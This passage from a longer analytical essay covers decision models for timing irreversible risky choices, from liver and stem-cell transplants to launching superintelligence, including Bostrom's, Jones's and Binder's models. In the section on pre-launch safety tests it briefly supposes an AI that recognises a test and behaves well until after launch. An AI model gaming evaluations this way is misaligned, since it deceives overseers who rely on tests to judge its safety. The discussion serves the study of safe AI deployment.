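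Having the transplant today therefore gives her 12 years. If she must choose a date in advance, the best is about four years away, which gives her 13 years. If she waits to have the transplant until the disease becomes severe, she can expect 16.7 years. A fixed date does worse because it may come while her disease is still mild or long after it has become severe.

Waiting is worthwhile in this example even though the transplant never gets safer. This is because she first lives through the fairly safe years with her own liver and can still get most of the benefit of a transplant when she needs it.

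### When to have a liver transplant

Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues (2004), in *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation*, worked out a rule of this kind from patient records. A living donor gives one lobe of the liver, and both the donated lobe and the donor's remaining liver grow to full size within about two weeks. Because the patient doesn't have to wait for a dead donor's organ, she and her doctors can choose when to operate.

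Their model is a Markov decision process, in which a patient moves between states by chance, with probabilities that depend only on her present state and what she does there. The states are death and levels of sickness, measured by the MELD score, which combines three blood tests and runs from 6 to 40, with 40 the sickest. Each day the patient can have the transplant or wait another day.

Let V(h) be the longest life she can expect from health state h if she always makes the best choice. Then

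V(h) = max{ R(h), w(h) + λ Σ P(h′|h) V(h′) }.

R(h) is her life expectancy if she has the transplant in state h, allowing for the chance that the operation kills her. The second expression, the value of waiting, is w(h), the day she lives through, plus the value of each state h′ she might be in tomorrow, multiplied by the chance P(h′|h) of getting there. The factor λ, just below one, makes later days count slightly less.

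V appears on both sides, so a computer starts with a value of zero for every state and recalculates until the values stop changing. The two-stage example can be solved by hand, using years instead of days and no discounting. In the severe stage, the transplant gives ten years, and waiting a year first gives 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, so she should have it at once. In the mild stage, waiting gives V = 1 + 0.88V + 0.10 × 10, so V is 16.7, well above the 12 years from an immediate transplant.

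The solution has a simple form called a control limit: wait while the score is below some level, and operate once it reaches that level. Alagoz and colleagues proved that the best policy must have this form if certain conditions hold. Sicker patients must be more likely than healthier ones to get sicker still, which the proof states as two slightly different requirements. The other condition is

[R(h) − R(h+1)] / R(h) ≤ λ [P(death|h+1) − P(death|h)].

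This means that when a patient becomes one step sicker, the fraction of the transplant's benefit she loses must not exceed the increase in her chance of dying before the next decision. In the two-stage example, she loses 17% of the benefit and her yearly chance of dying rises by 28 percentage points, so the condition holds.

If a transplant in the severe stage gave her only three years, the condition would fail and the rule would reverse. She could expect 3.3 years without a transplant at that stage, so she should have the transplant while her disease is mild and refuse it once the disease is severe. Leukaemia patients who put off a transplant until blast crisis were in much the same position.

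Alagoz and colleagues estimated the chances from national records of 28,717 patients and more detailed records of 3,009 patients in Pittsburgh. One of their examples is a 60-year-old woman with primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease that destroys the bile ducts in the liver. If the best of ten possible livers, from a 20-year-old donor, is available to her, she should wait until her score rises above 14. The limit is 16 for livers from donors aged 50 to 60, and 20 for the worst liver, from a 70-year-old. In some cases, when the available liver is very poor, the patient should never have the transplant.

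They solved 840 cases. None met all the conditions exactly, but the best policy was a control limit every time. This is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The condition on the transplant's benefit is especially hard to meet when patients decide daily, because becoming one step sicker can shorten life after a transplant by a tenth but adds very little to the chance of dying within a day.

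They also proved that if life after a transplant is the same for two diseases, the limit is no higher for the disease that progresses faster. This is consistent with the fixed-date formula, in which a higher background death rate shortens the wait.

The model assumes that the donor will wait as long as necessary, and it leaves out the donor's own risk. If the donor might become ill or change her mind, the patient could lose the transplant by waiting, so the patient's limit should be lower.

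### Transplants for myelodysplastic syndromes

In myelodysplastic syndromes, the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells, and the disease can turn into acute leukaemia. The only cure is a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from a donor, but only about 30% of recipients survive long term. The danger of waiting varies widely between patients. *Indications for haematopoietic cell transplantation for haematological diseases* (2022) gives these figures for untreated patients in the five categories of the IPSS-R, a standard risk score. The death rates are calculated from the medians.

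| Risk category | Median survival | Time until a quarter develop leukaemia | Yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 8.8 years | not reached | 8% |
| Low | 5.3 years | 10.8 years | 13% |
| Intermediate | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 23% |
| High | 1.6 years | 1.4 years | 43% |
| Very high | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | 87% |

Transplants have the best results in low-risk patients, who need them least. *Role and Timing of Hematopoietic Cell Transplantation for Myelodysplastic Syndrome* describes one group in which 80% of low-risk patients were alive without a relapse three years after the transplant, compared with 29% of high-risk patients. Many low-risk patients would have lived for years without a transplant, so this difference is weaker evidence for operating early than it seems.

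Cutler and colleagues published the first decision analysis of this problem in 2004. They compared having a transplant at diagnosis, some time later, or only after leukaemia had developed. Patients in the two lower-risk groups lived longest if they delayed the transplant but had it before leukaemia developed, while those in the two higher-risk groups lived longest with an immediate transplant. According to *Management of Patients with Lower-Risk Myelodysplastic Neoplasms (MDS)*, the data came from the 1990s and covered only patients under 60 with a matching brother or sister as donor.

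A later analysis looked at a gentler form of transplant in patients aged 60 to 70. The ASCO Post reported that lower-risk patients lived an average of 38 months with a transplant and 77 months without one, so their best choice was to avoid a transplant altogether. Higher-risk patients lived an average of 36 months with a transplant and 28 months without one.

Cutler's records described untreated patients only at diagnosis and when they developed leukaemia or died. Without data on gradual worsening, the analysis could compare delays but could not test the rule "have the transplant when your risk category rises". *Decision analysis of allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Della Porta, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) used records that followed 961 patients as their disease progressed, along with 489 transplant patients from a separate registry. An earlier study of 1,109 patients,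 *Optimal timing of allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, had found that life expectancy was greatest when patients had the transplant on reaching an intermediate stage.

Della Porta and colleagues compared two policies. Under the first, low-risk patients have the transplant after a chosen number of years, or sooner if they get worse. Under the second, they wait until they reach the intermediate-risk category, then have the transplant after a chosen number of years. The second policy gave younger patients up to three more years of life than the first. It worked best when patients had the transplant as soon as they reached the intermediate-risk category, and waiting another five years shortened their lives by up to three years.

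Having a transplant on reaching the intermediate category added 5.3 years for patients aged 55 or younger, 4.7 years at age 60 and 2.8 years at 65, compared with never having one. Adjusting for quality of life did not change the best policy.

A fixed transplant date would suit few of these patients. In the model, low-risk patients spend an average of 3.7 years before leaving that category, but 27% move to a higher one within three years. Waiting for a sign of progression spares a patient an unnecessary early transplant without making her wait too long if her disease progresses quickly.

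The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The transplant patients had a median age of 48, compared with 66 for the others, and doctors may have chosen them because they were fitter in ways the risk score doesn't capture. A small prospective study of lower-risk patients was inconclusive. *Lower‐risk myelodysplastic syndromes* gives the study's three-year survival as 60% for the 64 people who had a donor and 64.2% for the 15 who did not.

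Tentori, Gregorio and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and Genomic-Based Decision Support System to Define the Optimal Timing*, used a newer score that includes mutations in 31 genes. They had records of 7,118 patients from 26 centres in Europe and the United States. Their program simulates a trial that would be very hard to run. The simulated trial randomly assigns each patient a transplant time between one and 36 months after diagnosis and measures survival over eight years.

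In one analysis, patients in the low and moderately low risk categories generally lived longer if they delayed a transplant, while the results favoured a prompt transplant for those in the three highest categories. The advice for high-risk patients held up in a second group of patients, but the advice to delay held up only in part. *Allogeneic Transplant for CMML* summarises a similar analysis of 3,182 people with a related leukaemia. That analysis favoured delaying the transplant by 24 to 36 months for lower-risk patients and performing it within three to six months for the rest.

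Adding the genes changed the plan for 17% of the 3,172 patients eligible for a transplant. Of those who would have delayed under the older score, 19% should have gone ahead promptly, and 15% of those who would have gone ahead should have delayed. Tentori and colleagues report that average survival rose by 1.2 years. This can hardly be an average over all eligible patients, because the 17% whose plans changed would then have to gain an average of seven years each within an eight-year period.

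The eight-year limit also favours delay, for the same reason that short trials of aneurysm surgery do. The system shares a weakness with Cutler's analysis, because it records untreated patients' condition and genes only at diagnosis. It sorts patients better at that point, but then gives each group a waiting time rather than a sign to watch for, as Della Porta's policy does. Repeating the genetic test during the wait could combine the advantages of both, but Tentori and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated the score for that use.

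### What a test is worth

Economists call the extra value of keeping an irreversible choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. A typical case is a plan to build on a wilderness that nobody could restore. If planners expect to learn more about what the land is worth, building today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. They should therefore require more than a small average gain before they build, even if they don't mind taking risks.

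In 1986, Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel applied the idea to a firm deciding when to make an irreversible investment whose value keeps changing. With plausible figures, the firm should wait until the project is worth about twice what it costs.

Unlike a wilderness, a patient may not survive a year of waiting. When the background death rate is high, people die while the choice is kept open, so option value is a reason to wait only if the expected information is worth more than the lives lost.

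Suppose the remedy carries a risk of death of either 5% or 60%, with equal odds, and 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. A test at the end of the first year will show which risk is correct. Five more years of work would then halve that risk. In the table, success means living until the remedy is used and surviving it.

| Plan | Success if the risk is 5% | Success if the risk is 60% | Average |
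|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 95% | 40% | 68% |
| Wait six years without testing | 84% | 60% | 72% |
| Test after a year, then act at once if the risk is 5% and wait five more years if it is 60% | 93% | 60% | 76% |

The test raises the chance of success by about four percentage points over the best plan without it. The whole gain comes when the risk turns out to be low, because people then act five years earlier and fewer die waiting. So being able to respond to evidence can shorten a wait as well as lengthen it.

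A test is useful only if its result could change what people do. In this example, waiting the five further years is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 21%. If the two possible risks were 5% and 20%, people should act whatever the result, so waiting a year for it would only reduce their chance of success from 88% to 85%. If the possible risks were 50% and 60%, they should wait the full six years whatever the result.

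An unreliable test can be just as worthless. Suppose the safer method always passes, but the dangerous one sometimes passes too. If the dangerous method passes more than about 41% of the time, a pass lowers the average risk but still leaves it above 21%, so people should wait whatever the result.

Information can also arrive gradually. The acting threshold in the fixed-date formula assumes that the risk falls smoothly, but real estimates jump up and down as evidence comes in. If s is the size of a typical yearly surprise, as a fraction of the current risk, McDonald and Siegel's method gives

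p* = (1 − m1/m0) × b/(1 + b),

where b is the positive solution of ½s²b(b + 1) + rb = m0. With no surprises, b is m0/r and this is the earlier formula. In the base case for superintelligence, a typical surprise of 30% a year lowers the threshold from 19% to 13%. (The calculation ignores the fact that a risk can't exceed 100%, which makes little difference here.) People should hold out for a lower risk because good news may be on the way, and if the news is bad, they will be glad they have not acted yet.

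### Safety tests before a launch

Bostrom adds tests to his model of superintelligence. When a system is first ready to launch, its risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later, and developers run a new test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time.

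A single test result changes the risk estimate a lot. If the first test comes when safety work has cut the average risk from 50% to 40%, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to 64%.

The decision-maker can't observe the true risk, so the model uses her beliefs about it as the state, just as the liver model uses a MELD score. The computer works backwards from a distant final date in steps of about 18 days. At each step it compares the value of launching with the value of waiting, for every set of beliefs she might hold. This produces a policy that gives the best action for each date and set of beliefs.

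The best policy is usually to delay briefly and launch within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous at the start. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes makes it safer. It always lets people launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures.

Launches come early partly because the tests soon become rare. In the scenario from Bostrom's earlier model where safety progress slows in stages from 70% a year to 2%, the first three tests come after about two, seven and 20 months. The fourth comes after six years and the fifth after almost 17 years. Waiting from the third test to the fourth provides one more result, and about a tenth of the population dies during that time.

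Expected value improves by only a small percentage, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being few and weak. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If those two risks seem equally likely at first, then after five passes in a row the lower one is still less than twice as likely as the higher.

Real tests might be even less informative than those in the model. In the model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail, but an AI that recognises a test could behave well until after the launch. Passing would then be weak evidence of safety, and the 41% figure in the earlier example shows that people should sometimes ignore a pass even when the test provides some information. But Bostrom points out that real tests might also show researchers what to fix, which the model leaves out.

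He also warns that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If a company would launch as readily after a failed test as after a passed one, its tests don't help it choose the launch date. One way to tie the decision to the results is a risk ceiling, which commits an AI company to stop if the danger exceeds a stated level.

### Learning by going ahead

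People also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can either hold the scale of its technology fixed and learn as time passes, or expand and learn from what happens. Waiting postpones the benefits, but expanding is risky because the model does not allow the firm to scale the technology back if it proves harmful.

Some side effects appear only at a large scale and others only after enough time has passed, so neither scale nor time can fully replace the other as a way to learn. A firm that expands very quickly may still miss the slow side effects.

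Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a firm that gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy in their model has a better worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it likes risk.

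The reasoning depends on the firm being keener to expand than society is. If such a firm stays below the limit, it must think waiting is worth more than expanding now, perhaps because it expects to learn something important soon. Society, which has less to gain from expansion, would then want it to wait too. The regulator therefore only has to set a maximum and never needs to push the firm to expand.

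They also prove that, if the technology can have only a finite number of scales, this is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. The second property matters because a firm that expects a regulator to give in will plan for it. A limit that already responds to evidence is easier to keep than a fixed date that may look foolish once new evidence arrives.

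Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. The knowledge gained is good evidence for learning by going ahead. The lack of harm is a weaker argument, because an unwise gamble can still turn out well.

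In the model, a bad technology does more harm at a larger scale, but the regulator always survives to respond. Applying the idea to superintelligence would require a limit below any scale at which a failure could kill everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limit to democratic debate.

### Taking steps that can be undone

The method discussed earlier has a risk of either 5% or 60%. Suppose that, instead of waiting a year for a test, people could take a limited first step today that immediately shows which it is. The step carries some fraction of the full risk. If the risk turns out to be 5%, they go ahead at once, and if it is 60%, they undo the step and work for five years to halve it.

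| Risk of the first step, as a share of the full risk | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 68% |

A trial launch with 10% of the risk of a full launch is about as good as waiting a year for a perfect test. At 30% of the full risk, it is no better than waiting six years without any test, and at 50% it is no better than acting now. So a trial launch is worth having only if it is much safer than a full one.

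The first step must also resemble the full launch closely enough to show how dangerous the launch would be. A limited system may be safe because it lacks the abilities that would make the full one dangerous, and in that case a good result is little evidence that the full launch would be safe. The first step is hard to choose because making it safer often makes it less informative.

Doctors can sometimes try a reversible treatment before an irreversible one. Before a transplant for myelodysplastic syndromes, for example, they can give azacitidine, which slows the disease and can be stopped if it does harm. Della Porta and colleagues estimate that using such drugs from the intermediate stage until the transplant adds 1.3 years of life for patients aged 55 or younger and 2.4 years at age 65. Most of the estimated benefit comes from making the wait safer, but doctors also see how the disease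 responds before they do the transplant, which they can't undo.

A step can become harder to undo over time. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on an AI system, withdrawing it after five years could lead to deaths, even if it would have been easy to withdraw in the first month. Developers therefore need to decide before release which results would make them withdraw the system, and to check for those results while withdrawal is still easy.

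## Valuing later years, better years and risk

The formula for the acting threshold counts every year of life equally and leaves out how people feel about risk, but few people value their lives this way. Adding a discount rate, a quality ratio and a measure of risk aversion brings the formula closer to what people want, and each one changes the threshold.

### Adding a discount rate and a quality ratio

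The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly percentage by which later years count for less. It should reflect only pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. It should leave out the chance of dying before then, because m0 and m1 already cover that. The quality ratio, k, is the value of a year after success divided by the value of a year before it.

A year that comes s years from now has a weight of e^(−ρs), and a person's chance of living to see it is e^(−ms). Their product is e^(−(m + ρ)s), so a discount rate has the same effect as an extra death rate. A life expectancy of 1/m years is then worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At 3% a year, Bostrom's 40 years are worth about 18, his 1,400 years are worth about 33, and living for ever would be worth only about nine months more than the 1,400 years.

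The threshold follows from the same step as before. Suppose everyone waits a moment longer, and measure value in years of present quality. The people alive gain that moment. At the rate m0 + ρ, they lose the prospect of a successful launch, which is worth (1 − p)k/(m1 + ρ). Meanwhile the launch becomes safer, which adds rpk/(m1 + ρ). At the best date these balance:

1 − (m0 + ρ)(1 − p)k/(m1 + ρ) + rpk/(m1 + ρ) = 0.

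Multiplying by (m1 + ρ)/k and collecting the terms in p gives

p* = [(m0 + ρ) − (m1 + ρ)/k] / (m0 + ρ + r).

The best wait is still (1/r) ln(p0/p*).

Bostrom has the same result in different symbols. His Appendix C writes B for m0 + ρ, A for the value of never launching and C for the value of a certain success today, and finds p* = B(C − A)/[C(B + r)]. Substituting the death rates turns this into the formula above. If k is one, ρ cancels from the numerator and leaves (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is the threshold in his Appendix B. (One intermediate line there has the wrong sign in an exponent, but the final formula is right.)

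With a risk that falls by 10% a year, the thresholds are

- no discounting, k = 1: 0.0243/0.1304 = 19%
- ρ = 3%, k = 1: 0.0243/0.1604 = 15%
- ρ = 3%, k = 2: 0.0396/0.1604 = 25%.

From a starting risk of 50%, the best waits are 9.4, 11.3 and 6.7 years, as in Bostrom's tables.

Quality of life makes more difference for the heart patient. With the earlier values of 0.6 for a year before surgery and 0.9 for a year after it, k is 1.5 and her threshold rises from 49% to 55%. If the operation kills 60% of patients, her best wait falls from 1.9 years to about 11 months.

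### How much a better life can matter

Raising k shortens the wait by raising the threshold. With a 3% discount rate, the threshold is 25% if life after success is twice as good and 32% if it is ten times as good. It never exceeds (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), which is 34% here, however good that life is.

A better life, like a longer one, raises the loss from dying during the wait and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion. Once life before the launch counts for almost nothing by comparison, the only things that matter are the chance of reaching the life after it and how soon that happens. Without discounting, the 1,400 years already make life before the launch count for very little, so even an unlimited k barely raises the threshold.

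A k of two is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Quality-adjusted life years count full health as one, so a cure doubles quality of life only for someone who is now at 0.5. For a healthy person, k can be two only if life becomes twice as good as it is in full health today.

The ratio could also be below one. Without discounting, a safe launch would be worthwhile even if life afterwards were only 3% as good as now, because it would last 35 times as long. This is hard to believe, and it lends some support to the complaint that Bostrom's model leaves out futures in which most people live in servitude. With a 3% discount rate, life afterwards would have to be at least 56% as good. If life afterwards were worse than death, its quality would be negative, and extending it would do further harm.

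### When impatience favours acting sooner

Discounting reduces the value of the long life that success would bring, which is a reason to protect the years people already have. But it also makes people less willing to wait for a better life, which is a reason to operate sooner.

An extremely impatient person shows which effect wins. She cares only about the immediate future, so she compares the present value of life, one, with a 1 − p chance of k. She accepts any risk below 1 − 1/k, which is zero if k is one and 50% if k is two. As the discount rate rises, the threshold moves steadily from its undiscounted value towards this limit. It therefore rises if

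1 − 1/k > (m0 − m1/k)/(m0 + r),

which simplifies to k > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

In the base case this is about 1.23. If life after success is exactly that much better, the threshold is 19% at every discount rate. In Bostrom's tables, with a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 11.3 and then 12.5 when k is one, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7 when k is two.

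Bostrom says that discounting favours an earlier launch once the gap in quality, k, is large enough, and the threshold depends on how fast the method is improving. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, k has to exceed 3.4. At that rate of improvement, with k at 2 and a starting risk of 80%, the same three discount rates lengthen the wait from 22 to 27 to 31 years. For the heart patient the threshold is 2.4 and k is only 1.5, so discounting favours delaying the operation.

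### Refusing a coin flip

Suppose someone with 40 years left can flip a coin that doubles her remaining life on heads and kills her at once on tails. Her expected number of years is 40 whether or not she flips, so if only the average mattered, a small bonus should persuade her to flip. Bostrom thinks that few people would accept, and that many would still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life. D'Alembert had made the same objection to averages with his lottery.

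One explanation is that extra years have diminishing value. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula,

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is the amount of life and γ measures how quickly the value of more life falls. He uses a γ of 0.26. Doubling x then multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or 1.67, instead of two. The person with 40 years left should flip only if heads has at least a 60% chance, or if it gives her about 102 years instead of 80. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because the same odds apply whether she has four years to double or 400.

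With a 3% discount rate, a k of two and a starting risk of 50%, this risk aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. With a starting risk of 20%, it replaces an immediate launch with a wait of 1.1 years.

The formula also has the odd side effect of making the first moments of remaining life enormously valuable, so the best wait is never exactly zero. For a 20% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a best wait of 3.1 days, which shouldn't be taken as advice.

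A second problem makes the waits slightly too long. Bostrom first averages the years of everyone alive at the start, including those who die waiting, and then applies the curve to that average. This method applies risk aversion to the chance of dying in the launch but not to the chance of dying before it. Applying the curve to each person's own years shortens the 8.4-year wait to about 7.6 years.

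### Does 0.26 suit a gamble over centuries?

Bostrom takes the figure from health economics, where estimates of the exponent 1 − γ mostly lie between 0.65 and 0.85. One of his two sources is *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues. They asked 977 people in Spain how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in various states of illness. They then asked another 300 people to choose between sequences of healthy and ill periods, and tested how well the first group's answers predicted the second group's choices.

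Counting all years equally gave significantly wrong predictions for 34 of 41 health states. An exponent of 0.65 cut that to nine. That exponent implies a γ of 0.35, which Bostrom uses as his high value and gives a wait of 9.0 years.

The survey is good evidence that the value of extra years diminishes, but weak evidence about a gamble on superintelligence. The sequences lasted about ten years and differed only in the first year. The questions involved no risk of death, so, as Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out, their curve can't reflect risk aversion. They also point out that it mixes impatience with the diminishing value of extra years. Someone who uses this curve and then discounts by 3% a year counts some of the impatience twice.

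People may also refuse the coin flip because they are pessimistic about the odds. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured the value of extra years separately from the way people treat probabilities. It found that people value gained years almost equally and that their caution came from this pessimism. A planner should correct for the pessimism and set γ close to zero if it is a mistake, but should take people's caution into account if they stand by it on reflection.

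Extending the curve to 1,400 years requires the further assumption that someone who would give up one year in ten for better health would also give up 140 years in 1,400. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, call the evidence for such constant proportions mixed.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal over such a range. Bostrom's curve and an exponential one, which levels off as life gets longer, can both be fitted so that an even chance of ten years or immediate death is worth 3.9 years for certain. Under Bostrom's curve, someone with exactly 40 years left would then accept a risk of death of up to 93% for a chance at exactly 1,400 years. Under the exponential curve, they would accept at most 3%, because 40 years already provide 97% of all the value a life can have. Surveys about ten-year gambles can't show which curve is right at 1,400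 years.

Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, but he fits it at 65 discounted years instead of ten, so it is far less cautious and gives a wait of 7.4 years. When an exponential curve is applied to each person's actual lifespan, each year counts a fixed percentage less than the year before, just as it does under a discount rate, so the two lead to identical choices. The curve fitted to the ten-year gamble is equivalent to a discount rate of about 9%.

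A γ of 0.26 is reasonable for the heart patient, who is choosing between five years and twenty. It lowers her break-even risk from 75% to 64%. But surely almost everyone would refuse a 93% chance of immediate death for a 7% chance of 1,400 years, and anyone who would refuse is more cautious than Bostrom's curve implies without discounting. Someone who would accept at most a 50% risk of death for the same 1,400 years has a γ of about 0.8.

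### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk that would justify, first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and then in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones made up the 1% figure for illustration. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and if humanity survives, consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

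Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000. As people get richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption.

How quickly this happens depends on γ, which here measures how fast extra consumption within a year loses value. It isn't comparable with Bostrom's 0.26, which concerns the amount of life. If γ is one, every 10% rise in consumption is equally valuable, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is two, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the risk is 2%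 a year instead of 1%, society should not start at all, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

The caution comes from a limit on how good a year can be. With γ at two, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the present American average. A year is therefore worth six today and would be worth seven with infinite wealth, so wealth alone can't raise the quality ratio k above 7/6, or about 1.17. If the economy would otherwise not grow, infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

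Jones's second model compares adopting the AI, at a one-off risk, with ordinary growth of 2% a year. Because ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of the gain, even infinite wealth now justifies a risk of only 7%. If the AI raises growth to 10% a year, the justified risk is 4.9%, or 1.9% if γ is three.

The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer life. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the death rate plus Jones's discount rate (1% after allowing for births) falls from 2% to 1.5%. The discounted break-even risk is 1 − (m1 + ρ)/[k(m0 + ρ)]. With k = 1, and before counting any growth, this is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Adding the growth raises it to 29% if γ is 2 and 26.5% if γ is 3. Almost all of the case for taking a large risk therefore comes from longer lives.

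The result assumes that later years of life are worth as much as earlier ones, apart from discounting. Jones's curve flattens as people consume more in a year but not as they live longer, whereas Bostrom's does flatten with longer life. A person who thinks a second century of life would be worth much less than the first should accept less risk than Jones's figures suggest.

Lowering the discount rate can also reduce or raise the tolerable risk in Jones's model, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, a lower discount rate reduces the tolerable risk from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure relies on counting future generations, because births continue at the same rate and longer lives therefore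 make the population grow permanently faster.

The choice also depends on how rich people already are. With γ at two, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times consumption and would want to use the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while someone who consumes twice the average would refuse it at 1%. The curve doesn't work for the very poor, because it gives life a negative value below about $5,700 a year, and many people who live on less plainly want to go on living.

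### Which choices reverse a decision

The table starts from a 50% risk and Bostrom's death rates. The waits in every row but the last come from his tables, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Values | Break-even risk | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 97% | launch now | launch now | wait 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | never launch | wait 29 years | wait 11.3 years |
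| 3%, life twice as good | 72% | launch now | launch now | wait 6.7 years |
| 3%, life ten times as good | 94% | launch now | launch now | wait 4.1 years |
| 3%, twice as good, γ = 0.26 | 61% | launch now | wait 4.4 years | wait 8.4 years |
| 9% discount rate | 21% | never launch | wait 94 years | wait 14.4 years |

When the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is best under all of these values. The best wait ranges from four to 14 years, and the risk to accept at launch ranges from 11% to 32%. People who discount by 3% lose less than half a per cent of the achievable value if they launch after 9.4 years instead of the optimal 11.3.

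If the starting risk is only 5% and falls by 10% a year or less, launching at once is best in every row. Someone who expects AI to bring 10% growth without lengthening lives would disagree, because in Jones's model with γ at two, even a 5% risk is slightly too high to accept.

With slow progress or none, the same values can reverse the decision. A 3% discount rate changes the decision from launching immediately to waiting 29 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, or to never launching if the risk doesn't fall. If life after success is also twice as good, the decision in both cases changes back to launching immediately.

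In discounted years, waiting 29 years to launch is worth 18.6, only slightly more than never launching, at 18.2, while launching now is worth 16.3. About half of the people now alive would die before the launch if it were delayed that long. People who disagree about discounting can agree to wait while research is making the launch much safer each year, but if progress stalls, some of them should want to launch at once and others should want never to launch.

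## Deciding whose lives count and who must consent

If the risk of a launch falls by 10% a year, the best wait is at most about 14 years for every discount rate, quality ratio and degree of risk aversion in the last table. Changing whose deaths count can lengthen it to 38 years, because the formula uses a background death rate that depends on who loses something during the wait.

On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who already exist, so the relevant background death rate is ordinary human mortality. On the impersonal view, people who may exist later also count. They could outnumber everyone now alive many times over, so extinction is by far the largest possible loss, and the relevant rate is the yearly chance of extinction.

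### Waiting when extinction is the main loss

Binder's 2021 model takes the impersonal view. Let d be the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than the launch. Humanity still exists after t years with probability e^(−dt), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − p. Binder looks for the date that makes the product of the two as large as possible. At that date, the loss from waiting a moment longer equals the gain:

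d(1 − p) = rp

p* = d/(d + r).

This is the earlier formula with d in place of m0 and m1 set to zero, because Binder assumes that a successful launch permanently ends the danger of extinction.

If d is 0.1% and the risk of acting falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes 38 years to fall that far, compared with 9.4 years in the base case. The longer wait raises humanity's chance of a successful launch from 81% to 95%. It is a bad plan for people now alive, because 61% of them would die before the launch at the base-case death rate, and their life expectancy would be 565 years, compared with 700 if the launch happened at once.

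Many people care about both those now alive and humanity's survival. The table adds a separate value for survival, measured against what a safe launch today would be worth to everyone now alive.

| Value of humanity's survival | Best wait | Risk at launch | Share of people now alive who die first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| Equal to a safe launch today | 16 years | 9% | 33% |
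| Ten times as much | 31 years | 2% | 54% |
| Nothing else counts | 38 years | 1% | 61% |

In the second row, people now alive give up only about 5% of their expected years, and the risk of extinction at launch halves.

d is much harder to estimate than a human death rate. If it were 1% a year, the impersonal wait would be 17 years and the risk at launch 9%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. That is about 0.05% a year, which gives a wait of 44 years. But some of those people may have been thinking of AI, and p already includes that danger.

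In Binder's model, giving up on the launch is never the best choice. If d stays constant, humanity eventually dies out without a launch, so even a launch with a 99% risk is better than none. This conclusion fails if humanity could become safe in some other way.

Binder also warns that sharing a safety technique could raise the risk of extinction. A government that fears for its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity, and the technique might make a launch just safe enough for it to go ahead. The warning applies only if something would otherwise have stopped that government. If it would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 19%, a new technique that leads it to launch at 15% instead leaves humanity better off.

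### Astronomical waste

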